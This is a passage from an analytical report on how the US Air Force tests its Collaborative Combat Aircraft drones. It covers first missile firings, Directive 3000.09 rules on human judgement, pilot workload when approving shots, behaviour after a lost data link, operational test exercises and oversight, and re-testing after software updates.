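Each target also needs its own way of counting. Testers can count crashes per flight, but they need to count weapon errors per opportunity, because most flights give the software no opportunity to misuse a weapon. Opportunities include the times when the right decision was to hold fire. Testers should also record missed enemies and false identifications separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) makes a similar distinction for vehicles, calculating different confidence bounds depending on whether the assessor knows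 which kind of error occurred.

Live firings are much too rare to provide these numbers. In its first shot, the YFQ-42A fired one missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). By the zero-failure formula, one success puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 95%. To show that the software wrongly selects a friendly aircraft as a target less than once in 10,000 opportunities, testers would need 30,000 opportunities without an error. Only simulation could supply that many, and the result would depend on how well it reproduced the sensors.

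Requiring a human to approve each shot can greatly reduce the risk of shooting a friendly aircraft, but how much depends on what the human can see. If the software targets a friendly aircraft once in 1,000 opportunities and the pilot misses one such error in 100, the pilot will approve a wrongful shot once in 100,000 opportunities. If the pilot sees only the same misleading radar track as the software, they might miss half the errors, and the rate would be 1 in 2,000.

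## Testing weapon release and human control

Requiring a pilot's approval can prevent a wrongful shot only if the aircraft follows the pilot's orders. Testers therefore start with the missile and the aircraft and test the pilot's decision later.

### From an inert missile to a guided shot

Engineers first check on the ground that the missile fits, the launcher works and the structure can bear the load. Crews then fly with an inert missile, which has the shape and weight of a real one but no explosive. These "captive carry" flights measure the loads on the airframe, any new vibration and the effect on handling. The Air Force announced this stage for the YFQ-44A in February 2026. ASDNews' *CCA Program Progresses Through Deliberate Weapons Integration Testing* quotes General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, as saying that the service was following the same approach it uses for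 every other aircraft.

Launching a missile suddenly changes the aircraft's balance. An AIM-120 weighs about 160 kilograms. Suppose an aircraft carries one under each wing, two metres from its centreline. After it launches one, the other exerts an unbalanced turning force of about 3,100 newton-metres in level flight (160 × 9.8 × 2), and four times as much in a 4 g turn. An autopilot still set for two missiles may correct too little or too late.

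The missile also has to get away without hitting the aircraft. If a launcher in an internal bay pushes it down at 6 metres per second and its motor lights 0.3 seconds later, the push and gravity together carry it about 2.2 metres clear before ignition. But if the airflow lifts it with a force equal to twice its weight, it will be only about 1.4 metres clear. Open bay doors disturb the air, and the effect changes with speed, so engineers predict the missile's path for each condition and compare the prediction with high-speed film of the release.

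The cautious order is to drop an unpowered missile, fire one with a motor but no guidance, then fire a guided one with measuring equipment instead of a warhead. The Air Force's account of the CCA tests describes carrying an inert weapon, checking the data link between aircraft and weapon, and then launching, but it does not mention a separate drop. Testers may have done one without announcing it, or judged it unnecessary for a missile that many aircraft already carry.

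### The two firings

The YFQ-44A apparently fired its missile on 10 July 2026, the date of the flight shown in the U.S. Air Force's captioned photograph *Test phase* (2026). The Air Force announced the shot on 15 July. Anduril's Mark Shushnar described the sequence in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, Anduril's Lattice software received a target track (a running estimate of the target's position and movement), an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired.

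An Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) that the missile was inert. Wilsbach said that it tracked its target, so "inert" presumably means it had no explosive warhead.

Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, noted that nobody had yet publicly seen the YFQ-42A carrying a weapon. The Air Force announced the YFQ-42A's first shot four and a half months later, on 30 November. It fired from its internal bay, which Rogoway points out the YFQ-44A lacks. Carrying missiles inside helps keep the aircraft's radar signature small, but testers have to check the doors and the missile's exit as well as the launch.

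General Dale White said that the July shot let the Air Force check its digital models against actual data. That is probably the best use of a first shot, because engineers can then rely more on the models for conditions they have not flown. But one shot checks the models at only one speed, altitude and load. White also described the tests as "operational validation", although the same U.S. Air Force release calls them developmental testing. Wilsbach declined to give more details, citing operational security, so outsiders cannot compare the prediction with the result.

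### What a digital target leaves untested

For a digital target, a computer generates the position, speed and course of an imaginary aircraft, and the software treats them like a track from a real sensor. The Air Force has not described its own arrangement in detail.

An AIM-120 normally flies towards a predicted meeting point, using updates from the launching aircraft, and then turns on its own small radar to find the target. An imaginary aircraft reflects no radar signal, so when Wilsbach said that the missile "was tracking the target", he was probably referring to data sent to the missile or to a signal simulated inside it. The table is inferred from how the missile works.

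| Part of the engagement | What the shot can test | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and identifying the target | Nothing | Sensors, decoys and telling friend from enemy |
| Passing the track to the aircraft | The link and the software that reads the track | Errors and gaps in a real track |
| The operator's order | Whether the aircraft obeys | Whether the order was right |
| Launch | Separation in one flight condition | Other speeds, heights and turns |
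| Flight towards the target | Motor, steering and updates | Jamming by a real enemy |
| The missile's own radar | Little or nothing | Finding a real object against the ground |
| Fuze and warhead | Nothing | Exploding at the right distance |

The F-15EX fighter had a harder first test in January 2022. According to Defense News' *Eagle II gets its claws* (2022), the jet used its own sensors to find and track a target drone, then fired an AIM-120 at it. The Air Force cut the missile's flight short after judging the test a success, so even this shot did not test the whole engagement. Turkish and Australian uncrewed jets have also fired at real target drones.

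A digital target still makes sense for a first shot, when the most immediate danger is that the missile hits the aircraft that launched it. Testers know exactly where the target is, can repeat its movements and can make it fly in ways that no target drone could. However, they will need real targets, with jamming and decoys, before they can learn much about how a CCA would fight.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

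The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it applies to CCA even if a human releases every missile. Its central rule is that designers must make sure commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The rule dates from the first edition, which Wittes quoted in *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2012).

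The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and then realistic developmental and operational tests. Weapons must work against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a vendor's summary, includes the requirement that a system be shown to be reliable and effective "under realistic conditions". A shot at a digital target in empty airspace could not meet that requirement alone. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for artificial intelligence, so testers must decide how many runs are enough and what counts as a pass.

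The directive also requires weapons to stop or ask the operator if they cannot finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and displays. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive lists faulty interaction between human and machine as a possible cause of failure. If a confusing display leads a pilot to approve the wrong target, testers should therefore count that as a failure of the system, not only of the pilot.

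The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

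The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for it, told Breaking Defense. It also does not require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 edition, notes that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy.

Whether a CCA needs senior review depends on what its pilot can order it to do:

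- "Fire at that aircraft now." The operator has selected the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.
- "Fire at that aircraft when it comes within range." This is still semi-autonomous, because the directive lets software choose the moment to fire at a target that an operator has selected.
- "Fire at any hostile fighter that enters this area in the next ten minutes." The software now selects the targets, so the aircraft would need review unless it qualified for an exemption.

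The Air Force has publicly promised that a human will make the decision to release a weapon, which is stricter than what the directive requires. But White's statement that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "within pilot-defined parameters" could describe either of the last two orders. It is also unclear how broad a group of targets can be. The directive lets an operator select a specific group, which plausibly covers four jets flying together but not every hostile jet in a region.

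A semi-autonomous weapon is excluded from review only if it has no mode designed for autonomous operation. Testers therefore need to check the software for such modes, even if the Air Force does not plan to use them. The July announcement does not mention a senior review.

These rules may change soon. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. No new edition appears to have become public by early December, although the Pentagon may have issued one privately.

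### Can the pilot refuse?

The July shot showed that the aircraft would fire when an operator told it to. It provided very little evidence about whether an operator would have refused a bad shot, because everybody involved expected the aircraft to fire. The accounts from the Air Force and Anduril also leave out where the operator sat, what they could see and what else they had to do.

A pilot needs three things to refuse a weapon release on good grounds: information that might reveal a targeting mistake, enough time to consider it and attention to spare. Flight simulators are well suited to testing all three, because testers can show pilots wrong targets without endangering anyone.

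The pilot's decision time is the easiest factor to calculate. Suppose a CCA requests permission to fire at a target 60 kilometres away, and the pilot must answer before the distance falls to 45 kilometres. If the two aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of 600 metres per second, the pilot has 25 seconds.

Other work uses up some of that time. Say that flying the fighter takes half the pilot's attention, and that each CCA needs six seconds of it every 40 seconds, or another 15%. If tasks arrive at random, vary in length around an average of six seconds, and the pilot handles them in order, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average delay before the pilot turns to a new one:

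*wait = 6 seconds × u / (1 − u)*

Here *u* is the share of the pilot's time already in use.

| CCAs under one pilot | Pilot's time in use | Average wait | Time left out of 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 11 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 2 | 80% | 24 seconds | 1 second |
| 3 | 95% | 114 seconds | None |
| 4 | 110% | Grows without limit | None |

Each additional aircraft adds the same amount of work, but the wait grows much faster than the workload. Real pilots would answer weapon requests first, which would shorten those waits but delay something else, perhaps the response to a warning of an incoming missile. Testers should therefore measure what pilots neglect as well as how quickly they answer. They also cannot extrapolate from a flight with one CCA, such as the F-22 test in October, to the two per fighter Kendall planned.

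### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A pilot who relies too much on the software approves its mistakes, while one who relies too little rejects good advice. Testers have to measure how often pilots approve correct targets and how often they approve wrong ones, because either rate alone can mislead. A pilot who approves 98% of correct targets and 95% of wrong ones is hardly checking the software's recommendations. One who approves 2% of wrong targets but only 60% of correct ones prevents most wrongful shots but also rejects many valid targets.

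Suppose 12 pilots each fly quiet and busy missions in a simulator. In each type of mission, each pilot receives 100 requests to fire, four of them at friendly aircraft, for a total of 48 wrong requests per type. If the pilots approve three of these in the quiet missions and 12 in the busy ones, the error rate rises from 6% to 25%. The 95% confidence interval for the busy missions is about 14% to 40% if we assume the requests are independent. The real uncertainty is greater, because one careless pilot could account for several of the errors.

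This test would probably overstate how well pilots catch wrong targets. A pilot who sees a wrong target every 25 requests has a reason to stay alert, but if the software made one mistake in 1,000, pilots might go weeks without seeing one. Psychologists have repeatedly found in laboratory experiments that people miss more of an automated system's errors when it has usually been right and they have other tasks to do, so improving the software can make its remaining errors harder to catch.

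If wrong targets appeared at a realistically low rate, such as one per 1,000 requests, testers would need 48,000 requests to collect 48 of them. A reasonable compromise is to hide a few wrong targets in long training missions over several months, without telling pilots which missions contain them.

Testers can also vary what the pilot sees. In half the missions, the display might show only the software's track and its classification of the target as hostile. In the other half, the pilot would also get an independent reading, such as an infrared image. If pilots reject no more wrong targets with the image than without it, either the image doesn't help or they have no time to look at it. Repeating the comparison in missions that leave pilots more time would show which.

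Colonel Helfrich observed that pilots wanted less control as they grew comfortable, so it is worth testing them repeatedly. Pilots might approve requests faster because they have learned to judge them quickly or because they have stopped checking. Testers could help distinguish between these explanations by including requests to attack wrong targets without telling the pilots.

### When the link drops

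The Air Force says that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". The operator cannot do that if the data link fails, so how the aircraft behaves without a link is important. Under the directive, an uncrewed aircraft carrying semi-autonomous weapons may not select new targets after losing contact, but it may engage a target that an authorised operator has already selected.

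The seconds just after approval are the most dangerous. A pilot may approve a shot, realise that the target is friendly and send a cancellation that never arrives because the link has failed. If the approval stays valid, the aircraft may fire anyway. Engineers could make the approval expire after five seconds without contact, but an enemy could then stop a shot by jamming the link for that long. The right limit depends on how often links fail and how much harm a missed shot would do. The Air Force has not said what limit it uses.

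Testers can look systematically for faults caused by losing the link between approval and launch. If 20 seconds pass between the two, they can cut the link at each half-second, giving 40 starting points. Restoring it after one second, five seconds, 30 seconds or not at all makes 160 runs, which a hardware-in-the-loop rig could do in a few hours. In every run, the aircraft should either fire at the approved target under a still-valid approval or hold fire. It should never carry out an expired order after the link returns.

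A slow link can be worse than a broken one because the pilot may not notice the delay. If the display is four seconds behind, a target flying at 250 metres per second has moved a kilometre from where the pilot sees it. The display should therefore show the age of its data. The aircraft should also confirm that it has received a cancellation, because otherwise the pilot may believe they have stopped a shot that is about to happen.

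### Is approval by a busy pilot real control?

Campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch want the law to require "meaningful human control" over attacks. A pilot who is dodging a missile, has three seconds to answer and sees only the software's own track of the target might approve a weapon release without judging whether it is right. The Air Force could still say that a human had released the weapon.

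In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The batteries had human operators, but the Army had trained them to trust the software. A pilot supervising a collaborative combat aircraft while flying a fighter could have even less attention to spare than those operators did.

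CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. For CCA, this would mean examining the software that decides which tracks the pilot sees. A pilot choosing between two targets has little control if the software has left out the evidence that one of them is an airliner.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But the same report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also describes targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that envisages AI starting actions while humans monitor them. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine concerns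 future targeting in general, so it does not contradict the Air Force's promise about CCA, but it makes that promise look less permanent.

American officials have argued more persuasively at United Nations talks that the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise it earlier, when they decide how, where and why to use force. A commander who limits a CCA to one patrol area, after confirming that no civilian or friendly aircraft will be there, has made a real decision even if the pilot later approves a shot in two seconds. This argument is convincing if the limits are narrow and the facts have not changed, but much less so if the limits cover a large area for an hour.

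It is also fairer to compare CCAs with crewed fighters than with perfect human judgement. Fighter pilots already fire at aircraft too far away to see, relying on radar and software to identify them. If a pilot has the same information and time when approving a CCA's shot, that approval should arguably count for as much as a decision to fire from the pilot's own aircraft. But each additional CCA the pilot has to supervise makes it harder to provide that information and time.

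Simulator tests could settle much of this dispute. If they showed that busy pilots rejected only three in four wrong targets, pilot approval would still be a valuable safeguard, but a much weaker one than the Air Force's promise suggests. The Air Force could then limit each pilot to fewer aircraft, or give weapon approvals to someone who is not flying a fighter. That person would need a reliable link to the CCA, which an enemy would try to jam.

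## Operational testing with service crews and independent evaluators

Simulator tests can show whether a busy pilot has time to refuse a bad shot. Operational testing evaluates whether a whole unit can fight with the aircraft, including the mechanics who load it and the commanders who decide where to send it.

### What the test has to establish

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation reports mainly on three qualities. The first, effectiveness, is whether a unit equipped with the system can complete its missions. The fairest way to measure this for a CCA is to compare how fighters perform with and without CCAs, because an aircraft that flies perfectly can still distract the pilot it is meant to help.

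Suppose fighters alone protect a bomber in 60% of missions, and fighters with CCAs do so in 80%. To have a good chance of detecting this difference, testers need about 80 missions of each kind. If they fly only ten of each, the fighters with CCAs will finish at least two successes ahead about a quarter of the time even if CCAs make no difference. Using the same crews and scenarios for both kinds reduces the number of missions needed, but probably not enough to fit into a short exercise.

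Suitability is whether the unit can keep the system working in the field with its own mechanics, spare parts and training. If each CCA is ready to fly 80% of the time, a unit with four can launch all four only 41% of the time. With six, it can launch at least four about 90% of the time. Poor reliability therefore means buying more aircraft or flying fewer missions, and either reduces the benefit of a low price.

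Survivability is whether the unit can avoid or withstand enemy attack, including jamming and cyber-attack. A commander can accept losing some CCAs, so testers should check whether the crewed fighters return and enough CCAs survive to finish the mission. Cyber-attack matters especially because the Air Force plans to use one main supplier's mission software on both types of CCA, so a single successful attack could affect most of the fleet.

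Testers also need a way to score a mock battle. Crews do not fire live missiles at each other, so computers use the aircraft's real positions to simulate each missile's flight and determine which shots would have hit. This is called open-air battle shaping, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, wants the services to connect more autonomous systems to it. The office also says the Pentagon needs enough "enemy" aircraft with modern radars and jammers. A good score against older opponents would be weak evidence of how an aircraft would perform in a war with a major power.

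### What the law requires, and the faster routes

In 1983 and 1986, Congress wrote the main provisions on operational testing, including the requirement for a report from the Director before full-rate production. It wanted to make sure that weapons work in combat, whatever the other pressures on a programme.

The law only loosely limits how many aircraft a service can buy before operational testing. Title 10 describes low-rate production as the minimum needed to supply aircraft for operational tests, establish a production base and increase output in an orderly way. If the planned quantity exceeds 10% of the total, the Pentagon must tell Congress why, but it can still go ahead. Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35s before the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

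For CCA, 10% would be 15 aircraft if the total is 150, or 50 if it is the 500 the Air Force wants by 2032. The fiscal 2027 budget request would pay for about 33, so the choice of total could determine whether the Air Force has to explain itself.

Rapid prototypes in the middle tier of acquisition, the five-year route that GAO studied, have to meet a different standard. They must work in a demonstration in an operational environment and leave the service with something it can use. A demonstration can succeed without showing how often the system fails or whether a unit could keep it running for a month. The Director still monitors some of these programmes, and in fiscal 2025 the office reported on one such demonstration, of an Army air-defence system, and assessed the services' test strategies for rapid programmes.

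Services can also field equipment before its operational testing is complete. Of the 28 system evaluations that the Director published in fiscal 2025, seven were early fielding reports on such equipment, and five covered an initial operational test. The Next Generation Jammer, a Navy jamming pod, had one report of each kind, eight months apart.

The Air Force does not seem to have said publicly which legal route CCA follows. But "USAF Collaborative Combat Aircraft" was on the oversight list of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation on 30 September 2025. The annual report has no chapter on the programme, which is unsurprising because only one of the two prototypes had flown by then. The report for fiscal 2026 should be more useful because that year included the first exercises with service crews and the production order.

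### Experiments and tests

Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighter units for war, created the Experimental Operations Unit in 2024. The unit is about the size of a squadron, and its main job is to write a "playbook" of tactics and procedures for CCAs, so its exercises are primarily experiments rather than operational tests.

| | Experiment | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find better ways to use the aircraft | Find out whether a unit can do its job with it |
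| Plan | Crews change it as they learn | Evaluators fix it beforehand, with measures of success |
| Aircraft | Whichever prototype is ready | The version that units will receive, or one very close to it |
| Crews | Often specialists | Ordinary crews with ordinary training |
| Contractor's staff | Can help with anything | Do only the jobs they would do in combat |
| A bad sortie | Teaches a lesson | Counts against the aircraft |

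Suppose a unit wants to land a CCA, refuel it, load two missiles and launch it again within an hour. On Monday this takes 95 minutes because the loading trolley does not fit under the wing. The crew borrows another trolley and changes the order of work, and by Friday the job takes 55 minutes. As an experiment, the week has gone well. In an operational test, evaluators might ask a newly trained crew to do the job 20 times with the standard equipment, and they would count a 95-minute attempt as a failure.

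### Edwards, April 2026

The unit held its first CCA exercise at Edwards Air Force Base from 5 to 12 April. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports that a YFQ-44A flew in from Anduril's test site and that the unit's airmen then ran daily sorties from a simulated forward base. They checked the aircraft before and after each flight, loaded and unloaded weapons, and gave the aircraft tasks as it taxied and flew. They used a rugged laptop to upload mission plans, start the autonomous taxi and take-off, send new orders and manage the data after landing.

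The 412th Test Wing gathered data, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) adds that the wing's 411th Flight Test Squadron led the support work, which included managing radio frequencies. TWZ asked how many sorties the unit had flown, but its report gives no number. The Air Force's account omits failure rates, repair times and the time between sorties.

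On suitability, Anduril said that the exercise needed only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days' training. If that holds in service, the aircraft would be much easier to deploy. But an Air Force photograph from Edwards shows Anduril technicians working on the aircraft alongside the airmen. Jensen, the unit's commander, may still be right that a "warfighter" prepared and flew every sortie, but without a record of who did which repairs, outsiders cannot tell whether the unit could have managed without the company.

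The exercise also involved only one of the two designs. The other, the YFQ-42A, crashed on 6 April. TWZ asked whether it had been due to take part but did not report an answer.

### Valiant Shield and Creech

In June the unit worked with Boeing's MQ-28, an Australian-developed aircraft outside the CCA programme, during the Valiant Shield exercise in the western Pacific. Boeing listed eight types of crewed aircraft that the MQ-28 had operated with, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Boeing's MQ-28 Integrates With US Air Force, Coalition Aircraft in Valiant Shield* (2026). But D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, notes that it is unclear whether the crew of the F-15EX that flew with the MQ-28 ever took control of it. The unit also tried out a forward arming and refuelling point, a temporary site for refuelling and rearming aircraft away from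 their main base. That was useful practice for handling an uncrewed jet, but it provided very little evidence about the two CCA designs.

The unit returned to the YFQ-44A in July for a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Airmen serviced and refuelled the aircraft, loaded inert AIM-120s and launched it again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The YFQ-44A also flew with crewed aircraft in local airspace and took part in simulated combat scenarios. The unit assessed how many people and how much equipment it would need to operate from scattered bases. Members of the Dutch air force watched. The published accounts give no sortie count, success rate or list of faults.

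Creech was still closer to an operational test than Edwards, because the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center collected data there. The centre runs the service's operational tests and is separate from the programme office. Its commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, told MeriTalk that test teams can use exercises run by combat crews to inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process".

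This could save a lot of time, but it depends on how the centre chooses its data. Suppose an aircraft has a 30% chance of meeting a standard in any one exercise. If officials can run five exercises and cite the best, the chance that at least one meets the standard is 83%. The centre therefore needs to decide before each exercise which sorties will count and what result would be a failure. It has not said publicly whether it did so at Creech.

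### Emerald Flag

The 96th Test Wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has led the Emerald Flag exercises since 2020. The December 2026 event is the first large exercise for the Air Force's own CCAs. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As left Creech for Tyndall Air Force Base, near Eglin, at the start of the month. The Air Force confirmed that CCAs had departed for the exercise but would not give further details of the journey. It had not published any results by early December.

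The journey was itself a useful trial. Creech is about 1,785 miles from Tyndall, and neither aircraft can refuel in the air. The Air Force also had to arrange for uncrewed jets to cross civilian airspace, probably with crewed aircraft following them.

La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) names the F-16, F-22 and F-35 as the fighters due to take part. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, said in September that CCAs would go through the whole attack sequence live for the first time. In that sequence, the force finds, tracks and identifies a target, assigns an aircraft to attack it and completes the engagement.

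Testing the whole sequence matters because small chances of failure at each step add up to a large one. If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack works only 59% of the time. Running the steps together also exposes faults between them, such as a track that reaches the fighter correctly but too late for the pilot to use.

Bartlett expected the CCA part of the exercise to be small. He said learning to trust the aircraft would be as valuable as checking that the radio and the targeting button worked. Trust is worth measuring only alongside performance, because a crew that trusts an unreliable aircraft is worse off than one that doubts it. One exercise with four aircraft can reveal common faults and bad procedures but is too small to show how often a CCA will fail in combat.

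### The operational test office's fiscal 2025 findings

A good exercise does not guarantee a good operational test, as recent results from other programmes show. In fiscal 2025, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, which was similar to the previous nine years. Most of the systems the office could assess fell short on effectiveness and suitability.

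| Quality | Systems assessed | Fully met | Partly met | Not met | Fully met in fiscal 2016–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitability | 13 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivability | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 40 of 132 (30%) |

These numbers are too small to show that American weapons suddenly got worse. If the long-run effectiveness rate had stayed at 53%, four or fewer out of 11 would still occur about one year in five. The suitability result is harder to attribute to chance, since three or fewer out of 13 would occur only about 6% of the time. The mix of systems also changes every year. But poor reliability and immature software were among the common problems, and a few days of flying by a specialist unit could easily miss both.

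In 10 of the 28 evaluations, the office could not judge one or more of these qualities because early fielding and early operational tests had produced too little data. The CCA programme could easily have the same problem because it relies on frequent short exercises. Crews may learn a great deal from ten exercises with different aims without flying enough comparable missions to answer any one question.

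The office also found testing inadequate where the tested system differed from the one that units would receive, or where a service fielded a system early without first doing operational testing. CCA crews have so far flown prototypes, and the Air Force will not choose its main software supplier until 2027. Evaluators will have to repeat at least part of the testing with production aircraft and the chosen software.

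### The 2025 staff cut

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, roughly the price of ten CCAs.

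Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. He warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly, putting military readiness and public money at risk.

In September 2025 the Director's office had 173 programmes on its list, nearly four for each of its 46 posts, compared with fewer than two before the cut. The official case for the cut still has some merit. The services' own operational test organisations run most of the tests, while the Director's staff mainly approve plans and judge results, and a smaller office could concentrate on the most important programmes.

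The cut's clearest effect on a particular aircraft is the postponement of the F-35's cybersecurity tests. Output from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation also fell. Going by the dates in its annual report, the office published 23 of the year's 28 system evaluations in the eight months to the end of May 2025, five in June and July, and none in August or September. This is only weak evidence of the cut's effect, because the timing of reports depends on when tests finish, and seven of the 28 appeared in March alone.

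In March 2026 the office still had a temporary head, Carroll Quade. He wrote that it had kept its objectivity and independence, and described its role in the rapid fielding of new weapons, which he called a top priority for the Secretary. An evaluator can speed up a programme by finding faults sooner, but must sometimes advise delay, and a temporary official with half the previous staff may find that harder to do.

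Funding for testing could also shrink. MeriTalk reports that the fiscal 2027 defence bill passed by the House would cut CCA research and development by nearly $137 million. The Pentagon usually pays for developmental and operational testing from research and development funds.

### Early operators and independent judgement

Crews who fly an aircraft early can find faults while they are still cheap to fix. A pilot in a tight turn will notice that a command takes six taps on a tablet, which an engineer may miss. General Dale White has said that the unit's work also helps acquisition officials see the weaknesses of particular systems and improve the requirements for the next batch of CCAs. The operational test office wants to reduce or even eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from all three.

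In the U.S. Air Force announcement about Edwards, Colonel Helfrich argued that giving crews an "85% solution" today is far better than promising a complete one that never arrives. That is reasonable if somebody has measured the 85%, because the missing 15% might be a well-designed display, which crews can manage without, or the ability to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemies, which is essential.

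The Experimental Operations Unit is poorly suited to make that judgement alone. Its airmen help shape the aircraft and write its tactics, so they have a stake in both. They also get used to its faults. If the aircraft fails to act on the first order after a break in the data link, for example, a specialist would learn to send every order twice and soon stop thinking of the problem as a fault. A crew from an ordinary squadron would send the order once and assume the aircraft had carried it out.

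The Air Force's test centre is more independent, but it is part of a service that has ordered both aircraft and whose chief of staff publicly promotes them. The Director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense, so the test centre cannot fully replace the Director's office.

Early exercises and independent tests can share flying time if evaluators set the rules first. In a five-day exercise, the unit could experiment for four days and give the fifth to the evaluators. The evaluators would freeze the software version, choose scenarios the unit had not seen, bring in some crews from an ordinary squadron and count every attempt. One day would not provide enough missions for a verdict, but ten days under the same rules might.

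The Air Force has good reason to keep some results secret, since an enemy would want to know how often a CCA finds its target. That explains why the public has not seen figures from Edwards or Creech. But the Director can send Congress a classified report, so secrecy would not justify withholding the figures from the Director's staff.

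## Re-testing after the software changes

Evaluators can freeze the software for a one-day trial, but the supplier will keep changing it afterward. Test results come only from the version that flew, so after an update, testers have to work out which results still apply.

If a CCA makes 300 flights without a loss on one version of its mission software, the upper limit on its loss rate is about 1% per flight. If none of those flights counted towards the next version, ten flights without a loss after the update would put the limit at 26%. In practice, many of the earlier results still apply. New mission software does not change the strength of the wing or the thrust of the engine, though it may fly the aircraft in ways that earlier tests did not cover. Switching to a new supplier's software invalidates many more of the earlier results. Checks of the data link and the aircraft's side of the interface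 still count, but testers have to repeat nearly all the tests of tactics, formation flying and fuel planning.

### From a change to a new flight release

Suppose engineers edit the route planner so that the aircraft keeps further away from enemy radars. A careful team would then take five steps:

1. **Describe the change.** The supplier lists every file, setting and trained network that differs from the approved version. If the government has the source code, it can compare the two versions by computer and catch edits that the supplier forgot to mention.
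2. **Trace what it can affect.** Engineers call this change-impact analysis. Longer detours burn more fuel, so the edit affects the decision to turn for home. The planner also works out the route home after a lost link. If it now takes longer to run, it may delay other programs on the same computer.
3. **Choose the regression tests.** The team picks the scenarios that the change could affect and those where a failure could kill someone. It adds a random sample of the rest, in case the tracing missed something.
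4. **Compare the versions.** Both fly the same scenarios, with the same starting positions, weather and random events.
5. **Renew the flight release.** A change to the documented configuration needs a new approval. The airworthiness authority may limit the first flights, for example by keeping crewed aircraft away.

In the fourth step, a higher total can hide new failures. If the old version passes 950 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 955, the update may have fixed 25 failures and introduced 20. If one of those 20 is a collision with the crewed fighter, the update should not fly beside a fighter, regardless of its total.

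An updated aircraft that isn't yet cleared for one task might still be fit for others. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends data analysis that supports "task-based certifications", which clear a system for one task at a time. An updated aircraft could, for example, return to patrolling alone within days but wait another month for permission to fly in formation.

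### Edited rules and retrained networks

Engineers can often trace the effects of an edit to hand-written code. A software tool lists every part of the program that uses the edited part, every part that uses those, and so on. The list can miss some effects, because two programs can affect each other through timing or shared memory without exchanging data, but it usually rules out much of the program.

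The same method says almost nothing useful about a retrained network, because the same adjustable numbers affect its behaviour in many different situations. A toy model with only two such numbers shows the problem. It turns the aircraft away from another whenever this score is above zero:

*score = a × closing speed (in hundreds of metres per second) − b × distance (in kilometres)*

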